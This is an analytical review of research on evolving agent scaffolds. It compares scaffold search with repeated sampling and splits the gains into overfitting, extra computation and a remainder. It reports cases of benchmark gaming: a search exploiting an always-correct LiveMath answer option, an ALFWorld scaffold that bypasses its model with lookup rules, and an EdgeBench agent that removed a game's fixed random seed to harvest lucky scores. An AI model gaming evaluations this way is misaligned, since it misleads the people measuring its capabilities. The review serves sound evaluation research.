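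In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (July 2026), Wang and colleagues report that the studies behind AHE, Meta-Harness and the related method AEVO made no such comparison. They also object that these studies took their final scores from benchmarks whose tests had guided the search. Their own experiments address both problems.

### Four ways to spend five attempts

Each method had a budget of five attempts per task:

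1. In parallel sampling, the seed agent attempts the task five times independently.
2. In sequential refinement, the seed agent makes five attempts in a row and reads a summary of the previous attempt before each new one.
3. In scaffold evolution, all tasks share one scaffold. The agent attempts every task once per round, and the proposer edits the scaffold between rounds. Wang and colleagues used AHE for this.
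4. In scaffold revision for a single task, which the paper calls harness scaling, every task has its own copy of the scaffold, and the model edits that copy after each attempt.

The team ran each method with and without the benchmark's unit tests, the programs that check whether the agent has solved a task. Without the tests, the model itself picks the best of its parallel samples. Sequential refinement and single-task revision submit their last attempt, and evolution keeps its last scaffold. With the tests, the feedback includes which attempts passed. Evolution then keeps the scaffold that solved the most tasks, and the other methods can return any attempt that passed.

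The benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. Some of those 28 had relied on outdated software or had instructions that did not match their tests. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method began with AHE's seed scaffold. The table shows averages over the three models and two runs.

| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
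|---|---|---|---|
| Seed scaffold, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Single-task revision | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

### Results on Terminal-Bench

Without tests, parallel sampling improved all three models' scores by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Evolution lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3 to 69.7 and ended slightly below the seed on average. That average shortfall is too small to be meaningful, because scores vary by more than that when the same setup is run again. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, scored 59.4 with the seed in one experiment and 56.9 in the other. The 4.9-point gap between parallel sampling and evolution is harder to attribute to chance.

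The headline comparison of 82.0 for parallel sampling against 69.7 for evolution is unfair because parallel sampling uses the benchmark's tests to pick a successful attempt, which is why its pass@1 and pass@5 are the same. An agent working on a new problem has no hidden tests. When the model had to choose among its own samples, it gained about 4 points over a single attempt, compared with 14 when the tests were used to choose.

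Two comparisons are fairer. On single attempts, evolution raised the score from 67.6 to 69.7. On coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once, five attempts with the unchanged seed scaffold reached 82.0%, while evolution reached 79.0% on a pass@5 measure that appears to count a success in any of its five rounds. The whole difference in coverage comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which reached 74.1% with the seed scaffold and 64.6% with evolution. The two larger models average about 86% with either method. Editing the scaffold between attempts therefore gave these models no more coverage than leaving it unchanged.

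This is a poor result by AHE's own standard, which is what this report calls reliability. Lin and colleagues instruct the proposer to turn tasks the agent solves occasionally into tasks it solves every time, and tell it that pass@k is not the target. Greater reliability could have added about 14 points to the seed's single-attempt score, bringing it up to the seed's coverage over five attempts, but evolution added about 2.

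Feedback helped when the agent used it in the next attempt. Sequential refinement solved 87.1% of tasks within five attempts, 5 percentage points more than parallel sampling. Single-task revision did about as well, at 85.6%, apparently because most of its edits recorded a fix for the task at hand. For example, the agent failed a task that required counting the tokens in a dataset because it joined two fields before counting. The revised prompt included an instruction to count the fields separately and a list of the dataset's column names. A summary of the failed attempt could have included the same advice. Wang and colleagues add that a competent agent could have rediscovered much of this information within one attempt, and that a core of hard tasks stayed unsolved regardless of the edits.

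Doubling the budget to ten attempts, which the team tried only with Claude Opus 4.6, produced similar results. With tests, evolution reached a pass@1 of 73.6 and a pass@10 of 86.5, while parallel sampling reached 88.7. Single-task revision had the highest coverage, 94.4, but sequential refinement was close behind at 93.1.

### Tasks outside the search

Comparing the two methods on an equal budget for the search tasks ignores the main advantage of an evolved scaffold, which is that people can reuse it. Parallel sampling takes five attempts on every new task, whereas a good scaffold needs no further search once it has been found. If evolution produced a scaffold that worked better on new tasks, it could do worse in the comparison above and still be the better use of compute.

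To test this, Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. On the final test, the average score was 63.2 with both the seed scaffold and the evolved one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points with the evolved scaffold, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With ten attempts in the budget, Opus lost 0.3 points.

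The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Liu and Han found that rerunning an agent on hard coding tasks changed 13% of outcomes. At that rate, two averages of this kind would typically differ by about 2.5 points by chance, and the test could have missed a true gain of up to 5 points. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing among five scaffolds, since one lucky success raises the score for a single run by 10 points. In SEAGym, AHE did improve three models on held-out tasks, although those results were noisy too.

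Wang and colleagues conclude that evolution severely overfits its search tasks, meaning that its edits help only on those tasks. Their figures don't show this clearly. Single-attempt scores rose by only 2.1 points even when the search and the test used the same tasks, so there was little improvement that could fail to carry over to other tasks. It seems more likely that the search hardly improved the scaffold at all.

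### Limits of the test

The evolution method was tested under harder conditions here than in its original study. A budget of five includes the seed's attempt, which leaves four revisions. Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds and reached new best scores in rounds 2, 5, 6 and 8, so four revisions would have missed at least two of the improvements. They also ran every task twice per round. When one attempt passes and the other fails, the proposer can compare them to find where they diverged, and its instructions describe such tasks as the most valuable. With one attempt per round, it never gets such a pair. On the other hand, Lin and colleagues' method used about 20 attempts per task, so an equal-budget baseline would also need 20.

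Wang and colleagues switched off the AHE component that looks for outside scaffolds. That component also reads the agent framework's source code and writes a manual for the proposer. If switching it off also removed the manual, the proposer had less help in writing code that works, although its prompt mentions a separate guide. That would have put evolution at a disadvantage, but the budget did not count scaffold editing, which favoured evolution slightly.

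The study shows that a higher score on the search tasks is poor evidence of a better scaffold until the seed agent has had as many attempts as the search used. On this benchmark, a short search gave no detectable benefit on new tasks, while simple repetition with self-selection added about 4 points. The study doesn't show that scaffold evolution cannot work, or that the full version of AHE would have lost.

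Other work supports the need for such baselines. In their earlier study, Gideoni and colleagues asked a model to write 50 scaffolds independently and kept the best. This did as well as ShinkaEvolve, a far more complex search. When they retested the most promising candidates before choosing, the resulting scaffold was about as good as a ten-answer majority vote. On nine mathematical optimisation problems, one of their simple methods matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six, at a cost of $20 per problem. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that these baselines do not consistently beat both ShinkaEvolve and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, but the alternative it recommends is another simple sampling method. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Wang and colleagues' result and concludes that optimising a scaffold is worthwhile only if the search costs far less than methods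 that test many candidates.

### The opposite result on ARC-AGI-3

Wang and colleagues then found that changing the scaffold clearly beat repeated attempts on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's own report, the score for a completed level is the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, capped slightly above human performance. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%. Uncompleted levels score zero, and later levels count for more. An agent can therefore raise its score by completing more levels or by wasting fewer actions.

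The experiment compared sequential refinement with single-task revision and did not include evolution across tasks. It started from VISTA, a strong hand-built scaffold for these games, with its memory files removed. One version restored the memory, which the agent could rewrite as it played. Another also let the agent write tools, instruction files and automatic rules. Each run could take up to 2,000 game actions. The level counts below are out of 183 and sum the paper's results for each game.

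| Version | Claude Opus 4.8, score | Levels | GPT-5.6 Terra, score | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex, fixed | 44.3 | 106 | 4.6 | 27 |
| VISTA without memory, fixed | 43.3 | 112 | 21.1 | 88 |
| VISTA, agent edits memory | 59.3 | 136 | 25.9 | 114 |
| VISTA, agent edits everything | 77.5 | 154 | 38.2 | 121 |

Full revision raised the score by about 80% over fixed VISTA with both models, but the number of completed levels rose by only 38%, so much of the gain came from efficiency. This is clearest in the last two rows for GPT-5.6 Terra, where the ability to write tools added 12 points to the score but only seven completed levels.

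The baseline makes the gain look larger because the researchers had removed a memory that VISTA's human designers had built. Restoring it accounted for nearly half of Opus's gain (16 of 34 points). The rest came from tools and the other new parts, which raised Opus from 59.3 to 77.5 and Terra from 25.9 to 38.2.

The budget was also equal only in game actions. Opus read, wrote or ran parts of its scaffold 169 times per game with full revision and 24 times with memory alone, and none of this counted against the 2,000 actions. Most of these operations ran programs that the agent had written. A useful baseline would be a fixed scaffold with a place to run code, which would let the model write the same programs without revising the scaffold.

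Chance matters too, because each version appears to have played each game once. On the game cd82, Opus scored 10.5 in Claude Code and 100 in fixed VISTA, but on tr87 it scored 71.4 in Claude Code and 0.6 in fixed VISTA. Opus completes 131 levels if the better of these two fixed runs is counted for each game. A second attempt in a different fixed scaffold therefore recovers 19 of the 42 levels that full revision added to fixed VISTA. But full revision reached 154 levels in only one run, so repeated attempts don't obviously explain the whole gain.

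### Smaller gains on EdgeBench

The second set of games came from *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 long tasks. In the five that Wang and colleagues used, the agent writes a program that plays a game such as NetHack or manages a simulated theme park. It submits the program, receives a score and then improves the program. Both methods had 12 hours, including any time spent editing the scaffold, so this budget was more even than the one for ARC-AGI-3. The starting scaffolds were Claude Code and Codex.

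With scaffold revision, Claude Opus 4.8's average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 (13%) and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8 (8.5%), an overall gain of 11%. Revision did better in seven of the ten combinations of model and game. If the methods were equally good, it would do better in at least seven about 17% of the time. Much of each model's gain came from a single game. Opus gained 17 points on NetHack, where GPT-5.4 lost 1.4, and GPT-5.4 gained 14 on the theme park game.

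EdgeBench also counts only an agent's best score so far. In a game with random events, more submissions mean more chances of a lucky score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) lists a case from EdgeBench's development in which an agent removed the fixed random seed from NetHack and collected lucky scores over 311 tries. Nothing suggests this happened in Wang and colleagues' runs, but replaying each method's final program many times would give a more reliable comparison.

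### Why games might be different

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for the contrast with Terminal-Bench. The games are hard enough to leave room for improvement, they require the model to adapt to unfamiliar rules, and they provide detailed feedback throughout. On Terminal-Bench, a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve, and developers may already have trained their models for such work.

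Room for improvement seems to matter. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) compares several search methods and reports that its own gained least on a retail benchmark where every seed already scored at least 75%. But that can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.4 mini failed about 40% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and evolution barely helped it. The amount of feedback may matter more. A Terminal-Bench agent gets one verdict per attempt, while an ARC-AGI-3 agent sees the result of each of up to 2,000 actions and can use a new tool on the next one.

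The experiments also differ in method. Wang and colleagues' negative conclusion about Terminal-Bench rests mainly on evolving one scaffold for all tasks, whereas on the games they revised a separate scaffold for each game. The most direct comparison therefore uses single-task revision, which roughly matched sequential refinement on Terminal-Bench but made a large difference on the games.

### New capability or better exploration

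In the game tr87, the player has to match small symbols. With memory alone, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the 5 × 5 symbols as 7 × 7 and spent 1,320 actions trying combinations on the second level without solving it. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that read the exact pixels and compared symbols after rotating and reflecting them. It then solved the second level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256.

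More attempts of the same kind had not helped, so repetition does not explain this gain. But the executor wrote the program itself, in about 20 lines. It already knew how to compare patterns in code but lacked a way to apply that knowledge to the screen. That fits the definition of a latent capability, even though the levels it solved were new to it. Claude Opus 4.8 completed five of the six levels in plain Claude Code, so another model could solve most of them with a fixed scaffold.

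In lp85, a puzzle about rotating rings of tiles, Opus completed all eight levels with or without tools. A search program it wrote for the puzzle cut the total from 271 actions to 104, which improved only efficiency. In ls20, a maze with moving objects, Opus wrote programs that planned routes around them. The paper describes full revision as the only version to finish this game, but its results table shows that the memory-only version also completed all seven levels, at a lower score.

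These cases look like better perception and exploration by the same model. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar pattern with an earlier, human-built scaffold, which raised the older Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on another game, bp35. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, full revision raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.6 to 100 on tr87 but only from 5.4 to 8.8 on bp35. A scaffold written by either a person or the model can remove the main obstacle in tr87, but neither kind has done so in bp35.

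What an agent builds during one game may also help little in the next. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models wrote a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, revised it twice using records from five games, and played 20 other games with it. Over 27 independent trials, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five games and by 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4) on the other 20. The models still had room to improve, because scaffolds developed with human guidance reach 100 on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

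The average hides large effects in both directions. In one trial the revisions raised the score on the 20 new games by about 31 points, and in another they lowered it by about 17. Both results held up when Lehmann and Vahdati repeated the tests, so a model's revisions can sometimes make a scaffold much better on unfamiliar games, but they can also make it much worse.

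## Splitting a gain into overfitting, extra computation and the remainder

An evolved scaffold can score higher for several reasons at once. It may call the model more often, contain rules that work only on one benchmark, and include a better tool. Equal-budget comparisons control only for the extra calls. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that divides a gain into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder.

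### How the method divides a gain

The method starts with the search-set scores of the seed scaffold and the evolved scaffold. It adds the scores of two modified versions:

- The scaled seed is the seed scaffold with as much computation per task as the evolved scaffold uses. If the evolved scaffold calls the model ten times as often, the scaled seed makes ten attempts at each task and combines them, for instance by majority vote. If the evolved scaffold uses no extra computation, the scaled seed is just the seed.
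- The neutralised scaffold is the evolved scaffold with its benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled and everything else left in place.

Writing S for a score, the three parts are:

- T = S(scaled seed) − S(seed), the gain from extra computation
- O = S(evolved) − S(neutralised), the gain from overfitting
- G = S(neutralised) − S(scaled seed), the remainder

T + O + G equals the whole gain, S(evolved) − S(seed), because the scores of the scaled seed and the neutralised scaffold are each added once and subtracted once.

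For example, the evolved scaffold raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 37.9 on CREATE, which asks for many varied answers to each question and rewards their number, quality and variety. The scaffold calls the model 20 times per question with different prompts. The scaled seed recovered 49% of the gain, so T is about 18.6. The scaffold had no detected shortcuts, so O is zero and G is the remaining 19.3.

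An AI agent searches for shortcuts by reading the evolved scaffold's code, prompts and run records. It looks for rules that bypass the model, such as fixed answers and lookup tables, and for rules of thumb that depend on how the benchmark's authors built it. The agent then disables each shortcut with the smallest possible change. A human reviewer checks these changes and the choice of scaled seed.

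Ding and colleagues cap the published percentages, which hides some detail. They attribute up to 100% of the gain to overfitting, at most what is left to extra computation, and the rest to the remainder. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on CREATE, the scaled seed outscored the evolved scaffold, so G was negative, but the paper lists it as 0%.

### Results by benchmark

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of executor, benchmark and search method. Sixteen used Meta-Harness and three used AHE. The other six used the method from *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), in which a proposer makes small edits to one page of instructions and keeps only those that raise the score on a separate set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the proposer throughout, and in the AHE searches it was also the executor.

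The gain was statistically significant in 21 of the 25 combinations. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of it and extra computation for 14%, leaving a remainder of 32%. The averages differ greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
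| CREATE (varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% figure depends mostly on the researchers' choice of benchmarks, since 13 of the 21 gains come from ALFWorld and LiveMath. If each benchmark counted equally, the shares would be 44%, 22% and 34%.

The CREATE figure for computation may be a little high. In the AHE search, the evolved scaffold made 2.46 calls per question and the seed made 1.04. The scaled seed ran the seed three times, so it used more calls than the evolved scaffold it was meant to match. Still, SkillOpt can't add model calls, and neither of its CREATE searches produced a significant gain.

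### An answer option that was always correct

LiveMath is short for LiveMathematicianBench, a set of five-option questions about theorems in recent papers. To stop models from testing each option in turn without doing the mathematics, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in some questions with a statement that another option is true but a stronger result can be proved. This statement is therefore correct whenever it appears.

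The pattern appears in 21 of the 35 search questions. A program that picks the answer that fits the pattern whenever possible and otherwise guesses would score about 68% on average without doing any mathematics. All three search methods found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the statement's wording, SkillOpt made that answer the default choice, and AHE told the model to treat it as a serious candidate. Ding and colleagues attribute all of Claude Opus 4.8's 48.6-point gain with AHE to overfitting.

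The hint is valuable because models tend to avoid this option. When He and colleagues tested models on such questions, the best model scored 30.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.6%, which is below chance.

Held-out questions don't expose the problem, because 53 of the 124 test questions contain the same statement. The scaffold evolved for Qwen3.5-0.8B got all 53 right, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). This also casts doubt on earlier results, such as the SkillOpt study's, in which Qwen3.5-4B rose from 22.4% to 52.0% on held-out LiveMath questions. Ding and colleagues followed SkillOpt's split, and on their test questions, picking the statement whenever it appears and otherwise guessing would score about 54%. Yang and colleagues describe their learned skills as general procedures, but we can't tell from this score alone whether the model learned a general procedure or the shortcut.

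### The scaffold that stopped calling its model

In *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), an agent types commands to do chores in a simulated house. Each task follows one of a few sentence patterns, such as "put a hot {obj} in {recep}", where {obj} is an object and {recep} is a place to put it.

Opus 4.8 used Meta-Harness to evolve a scaffold for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that scored 0% with the seed scaffold. The code grew from 66 lines to 503, and the score on the 50 search games reached 100%. The finished scaffold never calls Qwen3.5-0.8B. It is an ordinary program that works roughly as follows:

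1. It matches the task against fixed patterns to find the object, its destination and any treatment it needs.
2. It looks up the object in a table that lists likely places for 47 kinds of object. For a tomato, these include the countertop and the dining table.
3. It applies a fixed recipe for the treatment: the microwave for heating, the fridge for cooling and the sink for cleaning.
4. It picks each command by rule from those the simulator allows, and has a separate rule for getting out of loops.

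The program also solved 112 of the 120 held-out games (93.3%). The search games involved moving, cleaning or heating objects. Of the held-out games, 75 were of types not used in the search: cooling an object, placing two objects, and examining something under a lamp. The program must have solved at least 67 of these 75, because only 45 held-out games were of the familiar types.

None of the games used in the search asked for a cold object, yet the program includes steps for cooling one. Opus 4.8 may have worked out these steps from the simulator's commands, but Ding and colleagues suggest that it already knew the benchmark, ALFWorld, which has been public since 2020. Shridhar and colleagues described their own rule-based program that follows the same kind of steps, and they considered such a program fairly easy to design.

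Ding and colleagues attribute the whole gain to overfitting, which they define as any rule that exploits how a benchmark is built and doesn't make the agent better at the intended task in general. The word normally implies failure on held-out tasks, but this program does well on them. Because it depends on exact wording and a fixed list of objects, though, it might fail if someone rephrased the ALFWorld tasks.

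Meta-Harness also reached 100% on the search games with four other executors, from seed scores of 0% for Qwen3.5-2B, 40% for Qwen3.5-4B, 36% for Qwen3-8B and 62% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Weaker models therefore tended to gain more, as they often did in the studies of model strength. We can't infer from these gains how well each model uses a scaffold, because every final score was 100% and the 2B model's scaffold doesn't call its model either. The scaffold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still calls its model, and it did worse than the seed on the held-out games.

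### Creation by the executor and import from the proposer

The ALFWorld search created a new capability in the weakest sense, because the agent went from solving none of the games to solving all of them. But deleting the executor, Qwen3.5-0.8B, would leave the score unchanged. The ability came from the proposer, Opus 4.8, which turned what it knew into a program for one simulator. This is better described as import, meaning that the search moved an ability from the proposer into the scaffold. Import can take an agent far beyond its executor, but this case gives no reason to think it can take an agent beyond what the proposer could already do. Some methods import knowledge on purpose. For example, *D-Skill* (2026) compares a strong model's runs with a weaker model's and writes up the differences as instructions for the weaker one.

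One way to measure how much of a gain comes from a stronger proposer is to repeat the search with the executor proposing its own changes and see how much of the gain disappears. *ASDA* (2026) reports such a test on financial questions. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained 8.67 points on calculation questions with skills written by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 6.33 points with skills it wrote itself. On the other questions, the gains were 2.78 and 1.58 points. The stronger proposer therefore accounted for 27% of the gain on calculation questions and 43% on the others. The rest came from Haiku's own knowledge and from seeing which of its answers were wrong.

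*RSI-Env* (2026) reports that stronger outside models were not consistently better at improving an agent than the agent's own model. However, the outside models used only one to seven of the 30 hours allowed in most of their runs, while the agent's own model used 25 to 29.

The capability of a scaffold that never calls its model may still come from that model. In *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a separate program for each of 16 one-player text games. The programs averaged a reward of 0.870, compared with 0.673 when the model chose the moves itself. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.707, and GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort averaged 0.844. The programs' lead over GPT-5.2 is not decisive, because GPT-5.2 did better than they did in five games and worse in three.

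Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these programs without help from a stronger model, revising each one about 89 times on average using feedback from the game on illegal moves and final rewards. It was evidently more reliable at writing a program that plays well than at playing well itself. The executor created the programs, but it did so with a programming ability it already had. The same would be true if Qwen3.5-0.8B had written its own ALFWorld program, but nothing in its results suggests that it could have. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral mostly failed at the much shorter programs that the Self-Taught Optimizer required.

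The information behind the AHE result on LiveMath came from the search questions' answers, which showed that one option was always correct. Opus 4.8 was both proposer and executor, so there was no stronger model to import it from.

### What the remainder contains

SWE-bench has by far the largest remainder. Qwen3-4B solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks with its evolved scaffold than with the seed scaffold. The method assigns three of these to overfitting, three to extra computation and seven to the remainder.

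The overfitting came from a rule that warned the model if its patch added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more. Successful patches in the search set had been small, but a correct fix elsewhere may be much longer. The remainder came from more general changes, such as a message to the model when a command has not changed any file. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 16 tasks, 15 of them in the remainder. Its scaffold detects replies that the software has failed to parse, and such failures could happen on any benchmark.

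These repairs are useful, but they look like elicitation. A model may already be able to fix a bug but fail because it proceeds as if it had edited a file when it hadn't, or because the software can't read its command. So a large G isn't evidence that a scaffold created an ability, because G measures how much of a gain might carry over to other tasks, not whether the model already had the ability. In these experiments, the clearest case of an agent doing something its executor could not do falls under O.

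Ding and colleagues treat O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on general improvement, because any shortcut that the agent and reviewer miss stays in the neutralised scaffold. These bounds hold only if everything they disable is a shortcut. The rule that microwaves heat food, for example, is also true in real kitchens, and a reviewer who counted it as useful knowledge would get a smaller O and a larger G. The shares also depend on how cleanly a rule can be removed. With Qwen3.5-4B on ALFWorld, SkillOpt wrote recipes and likely locations similar to those in the Meta-Harness scaffold, but as plain instructions. Its overfitting share was 44%, compared with 93% for Meta-Harness.

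T can also be too large. For Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench, the seed's score counted a task as solved if either of two attempts passed, and the scaled seed had three attempts. Both scores use the hidden tests to identify the successful attempt, which is the same unfair advantage that parallel sampling had on Terminal-Bench.

Luck also ends up in the remainder, G, because it is neither a shortcut nor extra computation. Qwen3.6-27B gained four tasks on the SWE-bench search set and Qwen3-Coder-30B gained six, and the method assigned both gains entirely to G. On held-out tasks, both evolved scaffolds did worse than the seed. Picking the top scorer favours lucky scaffolds here too, and the significance test doesn't correct for this because it compares the evolved scaffold with the seed as if the evolved one hadn't been chosen for its score.

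*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the size of this effect in Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored higher on a small set of questions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on that set was too high by about 14 points with 16 questions, 7 points with 64 and 2 points with 256. The two SWE-bench gains were 8.3 and 12.5 points on 48 tasks, so luck of this size could explain most or all of them, although SWE-bench tasks are very different from the questions in Hu and Tang's experiments.

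Scaffolds show the same effect. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a search accepted three new scaffolds based on scores of 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323. The same scaffolds scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. Hu and Tang recommend comparing the first and last versions on 64 questions that the search never used. This removes the bias on average, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points.

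### Held-out tasks and validation

Ding and colleagues also ran the evolved scaffolds on held-out tasks. Outside ALFWorld, 15 of the combinations had a significant gain on the search set. The held-out gain was smaller in 13 of these and less than half as large in eight. In both SWE-bench cases and two of the LiveMath cases, the evolved scaffold did worse than the seed on the held-out tasks.

A common safeguard is to choose the final scaffold by its score on a third group of tasks, the validation set. The team added this to all 16 Meta-Harness searches, showing the proposer each candidate's overall validation score but no individual results. Choosing by validation score instead of search-set score raised the average held-out score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath, and lowered it slightly on CREATE. It helped in ten searches and hurt in six.

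The validation sets were small, with 24 tasks for SWE-bench and 18 questions for LiveMath, so luck could still affect the choice. On LiveMath, validation also can't reveal the shortcut, because the validation questions come from the same source as the search questions and the shortcut would work on both.

*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for models that wrote their own instructions. In 11 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark, an evolved version scored higher than the original in validation, and nine of those 11 also scored higher on the test. With GPT-5.5 on LiveMath, the version chosen in validation gained 5.7 points there (two questions out of 35) but lost 6.6 points on the test.

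Liu and colleagues' results on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, are the best evidence here for a large gain that is due to neither luck nor extra computation. Test scores rose by 29 to 38 points for all three models. GPT-5.5 with the original instructions scored 31 points below the evolved version, even when it was given repeated attempts and a success in any of them counted. Each model wrote its own instructions, so the gain can't be explained by help from a stronger model either. However, they did not disable possible shortcuts one by one, so some of the gain could still be specific to the benchmark.

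Searching for a scaffold on one collection of tasks and testing it on a separate benchmark gives stronger evidence of general improvement. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved scaffolds from 300 records of runs on outside tasks. The result scored 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 5.6 points above the best baseline, GPT-6 Astra, and 76.4% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, a lead of 2.4 points. The Terminal-Bench lead is only five tasks out of 89, but it is unlikely to come from rules fitted to that benchmark's own tasks.

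## Whether evolved agents solve tasks the original never solved

An evolved agent can score higher on held-out tasks just by solving more reliably the tasks that the original agent already solved some of the time. In *Beneath the Surface* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues tested whether evolved agents also solve tasks the original never solved. They ran the original and evolved agents eight times per task and compared reliability (the average success rate) with coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once).

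The same comparison was central to a 2025 dispute over whether reinforcement learning extends a model's reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that training improved results on single attempts, but that the base model solved more problems when both models had 256 attempts at each. More recent work finds both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that the model learned to solve some new ones but lost the ability to solve a growing number of others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) puts the losses from a standard method at 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, and the new gains at 5.4%. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), models can learn hard problems while forgetting easy ones, so the total number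 they can solve may fall even when they have learned to solve new ones.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the result also depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained agent solved five that the untrained agent never did, and failed one that the untrained agent had solved. A split at least that favourable would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

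### The eight-run experiment

Wang and colleagues tested four search methods: AHE, Hyperagents, A-Evolve and GEPA. GEPA has a model review recent runs and rewrite the agent, and it keeps parents varied by choosing them from the agents that do best on at least one task. Every search used GPT-5.4, ran for 20 rounds and cost about $720 to $2,370. The team ran each method on MiniSWE, a small scaffold whose source code the search could rewrite, and on OpenAI's Codex, where the search could change only the prompts, skills, settings and code outside the main program. Running each combination on two benchmarks produced sixteen evolved agents.

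The first benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2, with 89 command-line tasks. The second was the 97 banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which test how agents use a company's internal documents. The agent serves a simulated customer and has to look up the bank's rules in 698 documents, which also describe 51 tools that the agent can use only if it finds them. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules require the agent to cancel it. An average task requires about 19 documents and 10 tool calls. Finding the documents is only part of the difficulty, because even when Shi and colleagues gave models all the documents they needed, the best model solved only 39.7% of the tasks.

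### Terminal tasks: more reliable, with the same coverage

| Scaffold | Agent | Reliability | Coverage | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSWE | Seed | 65.9% | 86.5% | – | – |
| | AHE | 70.2% | 87.6% | 4 | 3 |
| | Hyperagents | 67.7% | 85.4% | 3 | 4 |
| | A-Evolve | 68.0% | 86.5% | 2 | 2 |
| | GEPA | 68.5% | 88.8% | 4 | 2 |
| Codex | Seed | 69.9% | 89.9% | – | – |
| | AHE | 72.1% | 91.0% | 5 | 4 |
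| | Hyperagents | 72.6% | 86.5% | 2 | 5 |
| | A-Evolve | 68.0% | 87.6% | 1 | 3 |
| | GEPA | 68.1% | 86.5% | 2 | 5 |

With MiniSWE, reliability rose by 1.8 to 4.4 points, while final coverage ranged from one task fewer than the seed's to two more. This is what one would expect if self-modification only elicits what the model already had. However, the seed had already solved 77 of the 89 tasks at least once, so a new capability could have shown up on only 12.

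The reliability gains are also less certain than they look. The MiniSWE seed scored 56.2% in its first run, almost 10 points below its average. Without that run, its average would be 67.3%, and the gains would shrink to between 0.4 and 2.9 points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several unchanged agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and each agent's best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The spread would probably be wider on 89 tasks.

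### Banking tasks: a real gain in coverage

| Scaffold | Agent | Reliability | Coverage | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Net change on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSWE | Seed | 27.4% | 54.6% | – | – | – |
| | AHE | 32.9% | 66.0% | 15 | 4 | +4 |
| | Hyperagents | 32.6% | 57.7% | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| | A-Evolve | 26.3% | 55.7% | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| | GEPA | 28.2% | 58.8% | 10 | 6 | +1 |
| Codex | Seed | 30.3% | 56.7% | – | – | – |
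| | AHE | 36.2% | 62.9% | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| | Hyperagents | 36.9% | 66.0% | 11 | 2 | 0 |
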